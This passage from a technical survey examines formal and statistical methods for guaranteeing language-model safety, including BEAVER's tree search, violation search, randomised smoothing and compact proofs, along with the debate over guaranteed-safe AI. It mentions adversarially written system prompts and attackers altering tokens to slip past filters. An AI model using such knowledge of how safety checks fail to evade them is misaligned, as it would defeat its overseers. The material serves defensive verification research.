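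Dickson (2024) replies in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats are in the physical and social world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to show that the Perseverance Mars lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the risk to software, so perfect software would still leave about four fifths of the risk.

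His example for chatbots is misinformation. The developer can't know whether a user will put an answer in a private email or a political speech, so it isn't clear whose minds the world model should include. Misinformation is also hard to define from its content alone, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context. Dickson adds that, for every specification in the table, a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the proof belongs to the model that is answering.

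One commenter objects that Dickson attacks a broader claim than the one being made. The commenter argues that proving an arbitrary DNA sequence harmless may require simulating a human body, but blocking a list of known pathogens does not. In another reply, Martinez Suñe points out that the specification may itself contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't depend on a zero failure rate. Dickson had anticipated part of this, and considers an estimate that a machine will make a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time much less valuable than a guarantee that it never will.

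Other critics want to use formal methods as one tool among several. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. In an August 2024 discussion of *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, he asks advocates, as an exercise, to write a world model and a safety specification for a biology laboratory that block unsafe outcomes without blocking legitimate research on biological risks. Another participant, drawing on experience in cryptography, points out that researchers there have worked on formal definitions of security for decades and still publish proofs that turn out to be wrong or to use the wrong definition.

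Hatfield-Dodds also offered to bet up to $10,000 against $1,000 that nobody would produce a lock with a proof that it can't be picked. An advocate accepted, on terms that required at least three working copies by the end of 2026, but later put the chance of success below 10% because no relevant project had started. This is weak evidence about feasibility, since nobody seems to have tried, but it does show that little had been done on a problem far simpler than that of harmful advice.

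*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, published in early 2025, defends the framework, particularly against Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. It presents the framework as a way to use systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly because they could exploit human psychology. A critic in the comments asks how anyone would specify that an AI will not exploit human psychology, or enclose all possible human reactions in a sound model. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical.

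The two sides partly agree. Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim to have a usable definition of harmful advice, and Dickson accepts proofs about software. Formal definitions of harm exist, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, but using one requires an account of what causes what in the situation at hand. The two sides disagree mainly about how many dangerous situations engineers can reduce to something they can define, such as a list of pathogens. For a chatbot that answers any question, the critics have the stronger case so far, because the advocates' best examples are machines with a narrow job.

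### Verifying a program the model writes

Some advocates would leave the language model unverified and prove properties of what it produces. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building AI systems that provably meet requirements set by people, with the help of AI that can write proofs. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects*, a critic predicts that interval bounds on a model such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 would be too loose to be meaningful. An advocate answers that the model should write a program, a control policy or a simple network for the task, with a proof that its output meets the safety requirements, and that the model itself then needs no bounds. The advocate adds that a system that can't supply the proof should not act in dangerous settings.

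This avoids all the computation estimated in the earlier sections. The large model can have any number of layers and make any number of mistakes, because a separate checker rejects faulty proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker.

The program can sometimes replace an existing network. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted the algorithm as Python code, and the researchers used the verification language Dafny to prove that it adds any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. He calls it a toy example. Addition has a short exact algorithm, but it is unclear how much of what a language model does has one.

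People still have to get the specification right. If it requires only that a sorting program return items in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Adding the condition that the output contains the same items as the input rules this out, and a person can check both conditions in a moment. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that the main attraction is that people judge a short, readable statement while the proof assistant Lean checks the long argument behind it. Amazon's cloud division already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access permissions. But a proof only gives assurance that a program meets its specification, not that the specification fits the world, as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* points out.

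The main objection is the loss of capability. Another participant in the 2024 discussion thinks such systems almost certainly could not compete if the rule applied to every potentially dangerous use, even after a massive effort to improve verification. A critic of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asks what fraction of economically valuable work AI could still do if it were limited to tasks people can formally verify.

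How much capability is lost depends heavily on the task. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest translating programs from C to Rust, where the old program largely serves as the specification because the new one must behave the same way. Requiring a proof here would reduce capability only slightly and might even make the product more valuable. In the comments on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader who considers most of the guaranteed-safe proposals unready also expects AI to help with software security. But when someone asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or how to comfort a friend, the useful output is the text itself, and there is no smaller program to verify instead.

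## What can be guaranteed without bounding activations?

When the text is the useful output, a guarantee has to be about the model that writes it. Several methods already give guarantees about models with billions of parameters. Most run the model normally, so they need no coefficient matrices, but they cover fewer inputs than bound propagation, or their results hold only with a stated confidence.

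### Searching the tree of answers

*BEAVER*, first published in December 2025, bounds the probability that a model's answer to one fixed prompt passes a given check. The program stores a tree of the partial and complete answers it has explored, with their probabilities.

In each round, the program takes the most probable unsettled leaf. If its answer is unfinished, the program runs the model once and adds a child for every possible next token. If the answer is complete, the program applies the check, which doesn't require running the model. The lower bound is the total probability of the complete answers that passed, and the upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those that failed. Both bounds are sound after every round, because the leaves' probabilities always sum to 1 and the unsettled leaves could still lead to answers that pass or fail. The search ends when no unsettled leaf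 has a probability above a user-chosen tolerance ε.

Suppose a model has three tokens (A, B and one that ends the answer), and the check fails any answer that contains B. The next-token probabilities are as follows.

| Text so far | A | B | end |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

With a tolerance of 0.08, the search goes like this:

| Leaf | Probability | Action | Runs so far | Bounds |
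|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | run the model: A 0.7, B 0.2, end 0.1 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| A | 0.7 | run the model: AA 0.07, AB 0.07, A-end 0.56 | 2 | [0, 1] |
| A-end | 0.56 | check: passes | 2 | [0.56, 1] |
| B | 0.2 | run the model: BA 0.06, BB 0.02, B-end 0.12 | 3 | [0.56, 1] |
| B-end | 0.12 | check: fails | 3 | [0.56, 0.88] |
| end | 0.1 | check: passes | 3 | [0.66, 0.88] |

The leaves AA, AB, BA and BB remain unsettled. Their probabilities add up to 0.22, which is the gap between the bounds. The program can tighten the bounds here because no later token can remove a B. If it marks every partial answer as failed as soon as a B appears, the bounds after two runs are [0.66, 0.73].

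The example took three runs because three unfinished texts (the empty one, A and B) have a probability above 0.08. Any method that starts from an empty tree and expands one unfinished text per run has to expand all such texts to reach the tolerance. *BEAVER* proves that always expanding the most probable leaf expands only these texts, since probabilities never rise along a path. No method of this kind therefore needs fewer runs. The number of runs can also be bounded in advance, because the probabilities of all texts of a given length add up to at most 1, so fewer than 1/ε of those texts can exceed ε. For answers of up to 32 tokens and a tolerance of 0.001, this gives fewer than 32,000 runs, whatever the size of the vocabulary or the model.

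This order is optimal for reaching the tolerance, but a different order can settle more prompts. On one task with a 4-billion-parameter model, a rule that favoured branches where violations had already been found used 1.3 times as many runs but proved 73 prompts safe instead of 54.

### Results on models of 4 to 70 billion parameters

*BEAVER* tested five open models on three tasks, with 300 prompts each. Every prompt combined an ordinary benchmark request with a system prompt written to provoke a violation.

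- For privacy leakage, the model saw five names with their email addresses and had to complete a sixth. The check failed any answer that contained one of 3,294 addresses from the Enron email collection, whether or not it belonged to the person named.
- For insecure code, the model continued a C or C++ program from just before a line known to be insecure, and a rule-based code analyser checked the result.
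- For toxicity, the model continued a sentence, and the check failed an answer if a trained classifier gave it or any beginning of it a toxicity score of at least 0.5.

The threshold for a safe prompt was 0.9, so a prompt is risky if the probability of a violation is above 10%. If the bounds lie on both sides of the threshold, the prompt stays open. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and open prompts in that order.

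| Model | Privacy leakage | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Answers to the privacy prompts are short (at most 16 tokens) and concentrated on a few addresses, so the bounds are enough to decide most of these prompts within 15 to 26 runs on average. For insecure code, 40 to 54% of the prompts remain undecided.

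The main baseline draws complete answers at random and adds the exact probability of each new one to the total for answers that satisfy the requirement or the total for those that violate it. The resulting bounds are also sound, but a repeated answer adds nothing, and in the three-token example the answer "A" would come up in 56% of draws. On toxicity, BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as the baseline, which used 4.4 times as many runs. On insecure code, it proved 1.2 times as many, and the baseline used 1.5 times as many runs. On privacy, the two reached nearly the same verdicts, but the baseline needed 13 times as many runs.

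This baseline is a demanding way to use samples because it counts only what it has proved. For Gemma-3-12B, the upper bound on the probability of a non-toxic answer averaged 0.317, so violations made up at least 68% of the probability on average. If the true rate of toxic answers to a prompt were 10% or less, the chance of seeing at least 14 in 20 random answers would be at most about 2 in 10 billion. Twenty answers take at most 640 model runs, close to BEAVER's average of 595. When violations are this common, BEAVER therefore gives proof where ordinary sampling gives near-certainty, but it finds little that sampling would miss.

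The time and memory required are modest. With 32 prompts running at once, each took about two minutes on the two longer tasks, and all 300 finished in under 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, or two GPUs for the 70-billion-parameter model. The tree took at most about 5 MB, whereas linear bounds need 137 GB of coefficients for one free token in the large example model.

### What the tree search leaves out

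Longer answers are the main difficulty. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step of a 500-token answer. After 66 tokens, even the most probable text has a probability below 0.001, so a search with a tolerance of 0.001 stops before reaching a complete answer. The bounds then stay at [0, 1] unless the check can detect violations in incomplete answers. A smaller tolerance helps, but it requires many more runs. For Qwen3-4B on insecure code, lowering it from 0.01 to 0.0001 increased the average number of runs from about 220 to 6,100 and reduced the open prompts from 176 to 99.

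*BEAVER* also tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. It sampled chains at random and bounded the answer that follows each one. For one 30-billion-parameter model, 301 of 500 chains on toxicity ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could prove only one of the resulting answers safe, because the model can phrase a refusal in many ways and each phrasing was less probable than the tolerance. On insecure code, the same model drafted code that passed the check in 164 chains, but the final answer was provably risky in 80 of them. In the cases inspected, the draft had stopped before the insecure line.

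The bounds also hold only for the exact prompt. If a user changes one word, the program has to start again, whereas a single calculation with linear bounds covers a whole region of inputs. Similar prompts can be verified one by one, but their number grows quickly. The earlier example with seven synonyms for each of ten words has 1.07 billion versions. Verifying them all would take about 150 years on one GPU at the four to five seconds per prompt that BEAVER averaged when running many at once. There is also little reason to expect the versions to behave alike, since Gross and colleagues found in their experiments that swapping synonymous terms in the starting text can change a model's behaviour significantly.

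Finally, the proofs apply only to the probabilities that the program received. When the developers repeated a test with a larger budget, the counts changed by up to two prompts per category, partly because the model's server returned slightly different probabilities in each run. Bound propagation has the same rounding problem, but there the error adds to bounds that are already loose. The reported results also assume that the system samples from the model's unmodified probabilities (a temperature of 1), so they don't carry over to a service with other settings.

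### Looking only for violations

A search can also concentrate on the answers most likely to break the rule. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) compute a lower bound on the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt. They run the model on 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers, average the activations of each group and take the difference to get a direction that tends to accompany harmful text. Their program then expands the partial answers that have both a high probability and activations pointing in this direction.

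The bound is sound even though the direction comes from examples and has no guarantee of its own. The bound is the sum of the exact probabilities of separate answers that the check has rejected, and a poor direction can only make that sum smaller. The method assumes that a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows.

The experiments used Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Phi-4, which has 14 billion, and tested them on requests for dangerous information. In one experiment with the 3-billion-parameter model, ordinary sampling of about 1,000 tokens produced no violation, so the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a violation ran from 0 to an upper limit of 4 to 5%, depending on the settings. With the same number of tokens, the search proved that this probability was above zero, with lower bounds of up to 6 in 10 million. In another case, it found an unlikely token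 after which the model gave the forbidden answer.

These bounds prove that a violation is possible, but they are far too low to show how likely it is. The method also can't prove a prompt safe, because it gives no upper bound on violations. *BEAVER* reimplements this method and compares it with its own on 50 prompts per task. With the same budget, this method proved 20 toxicity prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B, and BEAVER proved 47. For Qwen3-4B, the numbers were 6 and 8.

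### Guarantees with a stated confidence

Sampling alone gives a guarantee if the user accepts a small chance that it is wrong. The usual tool is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which contains the true probability of a violation with at least the chosen confidence. If none of n independent answers violates the property, the upper end of the 95% interval is

1 − 0.025^(1/n).

For 300 answers, this is 1.2%. Lowering it to one in a million requires 3.7 million answers without a violation. For the large example model and answers of 500 tokens, that takes about eight hours on the processor used in the earlier estimates. The method works for answers of any length and needs no access to the weights or probabilities, so it can also be used on a model behind a web service. But rarer violations require more answers, and the confidence level refers to the sampling procedure.

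The samples can also be prompts. For each task, *BEAVER* defines a distribution over all combinations of a benchmark request and a system prompt from an adversarial family. The 300 prompts in the table above are random draws from it. For Qwen3-4B on privacy, 153 of the 300 were provably risky, so with 95% confidence, between 45% and 57% of the distribution would be too. Across the five models, at least 42% of the privacy prompts and at least 27% of the insecure code prompts are risky with this confidence. On toxicity, the figure ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to 90% for Gemma-3-12B.

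Only the lower ends bound the true share of risky prompts, because open prompts might be risky too. On insecure code, Qwen3-4B had 103 risky and 143 open prompts, so the true share could be from 29% to over 80%.

Sampling was arguably unnecessary for these distributions because they are finite. The privacy distribution has 10,000 prompts, and at the reported average of 0.4 seconds each, checking them all would take just over an hour per model. The other two would take five to six hours. Checking every prompt would turn the statement about risky prompts into a proof for the whole distribution. Sampling becomes essential for larger distributions, such as the prompts that real users send.

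### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee about changes to an input without examining the model's internals. As Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) describe it in *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, the method adds random noise to the input and analyses the outputs of the resulting "smoothed" classifier. That classifier returns the label the original model outputs most often under the noise.

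For text, the noise can consist of hiding tokens. Suppose a classifier decides whether a prompt asks for something forbidden. The program hides each token with a probability of 90%, runs the classifier on what is left, repeats this for many random choices and takes the majority vote. Now let an attacker replace any three tokens. The classifier sees at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

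In the other 73% of cases the model's input is exactly what it would have been without the attack, so the share of votes for a label can fall by at most 27 percentage points. If 850 of 1,000 random runs vote "forbidden", the true share is at least 81% with 99% confidence, so it stays above 50% after the attack and the verdict doesn't change. For a prompt of 2,048 tokens, the guarantee from those 1,000 runs covers about 5 × 10²⁴ altered prompts with three replaced tokens, however many layers the model has.

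The guarantee applies only to the voting system, and the classifier has to recognise a forbidden request from a tenth of its words. The argument also needs a vote between a few labels, so it suits a filter in front of a language model better than the model itself, whose answers to different fragments would rarely be the same text. Insertions again need separate treatment.

Adding Gaussian noise to embeddings avoids hiding words, but in high dimensions the noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. If the most probable label has probability p under noise with standard deviation σ, the standard result guarantees that it stays the most probable for any change to the embedding within a Euclidean radius of σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With p = 0.99, the radius is 2.33σ. In an embedding of 4,096 numbers, a typical noise vector has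 length 64σ, about 27 times that radius. A radius large enough to include another word's embedding might require noise that makes the original word unrecognisable.

Marzari and colleagues combine sampling with bound propagation. They run the network on random points from the input region and use the smallest and largest values seen at each neuron in place of sound intermediate bounds. They then compute linear bounds as usual. On image classifiers, the radii they could prove with at least 99% confidence were up to 3.6 times larger than those of sound methods and up to 2.3 times larger than those of randomised smoothing.

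The number of random points needed to estimate one end of one range doesn't depend on the dimension. After n draws, the chance that values exceed the largest one seen on more than a share s of the region is at most (1 − s)ⁿ, so about 4,600 draws are enough for a share of 0.1% and a chance of 1%. Values in the remaining share can still be much larger. For example, the sum of 4,096 inputs that each lie in [−1, 1] can reach 4,096, but the largest of 4,600 random sums will usually be about 135. Marzari and colleagues use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, to limit how far the true extremes can lie beyond the sampled ones. It is doubtful that this would work well with thousands of free coordinates, because random points come nowhere near the corner of the region that an attacker would choose.

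### Verifying a simpler model in its place

Some methods replace the language model with a smaller mathematical object and prove properties of that object. The proof applies to the language model only to the extent that the two agree.

Gross and colleagues build a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Each state stands for a text that the language model could produce from one starting string. A function chosen by the user assigns each text a number, such as its count of gendered words. The standard model checker Storm computes the probability of a temporal property. Their tool also accepts several functions at once, so a user can ask about texts that are both biased and negative in tone.

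They applied it to models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, among others. For Gemma, the three most probable tokens had a combined probability of 90% on average, which suggests keeping three per step. Ten steps would then take about 29,500 runs and produce 59,049 texts.

Storm's answer is exact for this reduced chain. Gross and colleagues send the probability of the omitted tokens to separate end states and do not rescale the rest, so the omission is easy to account for. If a violation has a probability of 2% in the chain and the end states hold 30%, the true probability is between 2% and 32%. The result can therefore be read as a sound interval, like BEAVER's. The two methods use their runs differently, because Gross and colleagues' fixed cut-off at each step keeps improbable texts that follow an improbable start and discards more probable ones elsewhere.

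The weighted automata of Agarwal and colleagues (October 2026) are a more ambitious replacement, because they are meant to describe the model's behaviour on all short strings. In the matrix mentioned earlier, each row stands for the beginning of a string, each column stands for a continuation, and each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. If the output halved with every token, each row would be a multiple of every other row, and an automaton with one state would reproduce the model exactly. In general, the number of states needed is the rank of the matrix (the number of independent rows). The matrix for a real model will rarely have a low rank, so the method keeps only the r strongest patterns, which introduces an error that depends on what it drops.

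That error limits what the automaton can prove. Agarwal and colleagues measure the distance between two distributions by adding up the differences in probability over all strings. If this distance is 0.02, the probability of any event can differ by up to 0.01. So if the automaton never produces a forbidden string, we can conclude only that the model produces one less than about 1% of the time.

They also propose a statistical test of whether a model's outputs are close to a given automaton. The test needs only samples, but the number required grows almost in proportion to the number of possible strings. With the vocabulary of the large example model and strings of at most two tokens, their formula gives roughly three billion samples at 95% confidence, before multiplying by an unspecified constant.

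The theory of Agarwal and colleagues also needs some repair. Their recursion for attention already produces a weighted average, but their output step divides by the sum of the exponentials again. For the earlier example with scores 0 and ln 3 and values 4 and 8, this gives 1.75 instead of 7. Removing the division from the output step fixes the error. They also state that the test accepts every model closer than a threshold ε and rejects every model further away. No finite sample can achieve this, because two models just on either side of the threshold can be almost identical. A workable test needs a gap between the distances it accepts and those it rejects. Agarwal and colleagues have not implemented the method on a real transformer.

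### Proofs that use an explanation

A person who understands how a network works can sometimes prove more about it with less computation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this idea on transformers with one attention layer and no feed-forward network, trained to output the largest of K numbers. The proofs give a lower bound on each model's accuracy over all inputs to the task.

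Suppose there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4. Testing every input takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs of the model. Now suppose the weights suggest that the model attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. A simplified proof, which ignores the effects of position and the last token's direct path to the output, could go as follows.

1. For every query and every pair of numbers, check that the larger number's attention score exceeds the smaller one's by at least 8. The other three positions together then get at most 3/(3 + e⁸), or 0.1%, of the attention.
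2. Check that full attention to any number gives it a lead of at least 5 over every other output.
3. Check that full attention to any wrong number puts the correct output behind by at most 50.
4. Combine these. The correct output leads by at least 0.999 × 5 − 0.001 × 50 ≈ 4.9, so the model is right on every input.

The proof needs one table of 64 × 64 scores and one of 64 × 64 output values, about 8,200 numbers in total. It still bounds a few quantities inside the network, which a person chose because they matter, and each bound holds for every input.

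*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes two aims for such a proof, a tight bound and little computation. A proof based on a wrong explanation misses at least one of them. If the model did not attend to the largest number, the first check would fail or the guaranteed accuracy would be low. The tightness of the bound therefore also measures how faithful the explanation is.

The experiments in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* gave preliminary evidence that more understanding leads to shorter proofs, although the part of the proof about copying the number to the output could not be shortened much. The main obstacle was "compounding structureless errors". An explanation rarely accounts for every weight exactly, and the proof has to use the worst case for the remainder at each step. These allowances add up, much as the errors of linear bounds do from layer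 to layer. The paper suggests replacing worst-case assumptions with typical-case estimates, but the result would no longer be a proof. It leaves models with feed-forward networks or normalisation to future work. *Evaluating Explanations* lists two follow-ups to the method, from 2024 and 2025.

### The methods side by side

The last column gives the size of the largest model tested with each method, and the methods have different limits. BEAVER runs out of budget on long answers well before the model becomes too large to run, while compact proofs depend on how much of a network people can explain.

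| Method | Guarantee | Inputs covered | Strength | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation | a class or token keeps the highest score | every point in a region around one text | proof, if the bounds allow for rounding | six-layer classifier with 9.4 million weights in its layers |
| *BEAVER* | lower and upper bounds on the probability that an answer passes a check | one listed prompt at a time | proof for the probabilities the program receives | 70 billion parameters |
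| Search by Nazeri and colleagues | lower bound on the probability of a violation | one listed prompt at a time | proof, as above | 14 billion parameters |
| Clopper–Pearson interval over BEAVER's verdicts | minimum share of risky prompts | a distribution of prompts | 95% or 99% confidence | 70 billion parameters |
| Randomised smoothing | the majority label stays the same | every input within a radius or a number of replaced tokens | stated confidence, for the voting system only | image classifiers, in the tests of Marzari and colleagues |
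| Bound propagation with sampled ranges | a class keeps the highest score | a region around one input | at least 99% confidence | image classifiers |
| Model checking by Gross and colleagues | probability of a temporal property | one starting text | exact for a chain that omits unlikely tokens | models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families |
| Weighted automata | closeness to an automaton that can be analysed | all strings, with error bounds that rely on short ones | approximation, with a statistical test | none; theory for one attention layer |
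| Compact proofs | minimum accuracy on a task | every input to the task | proof | one attention layer |
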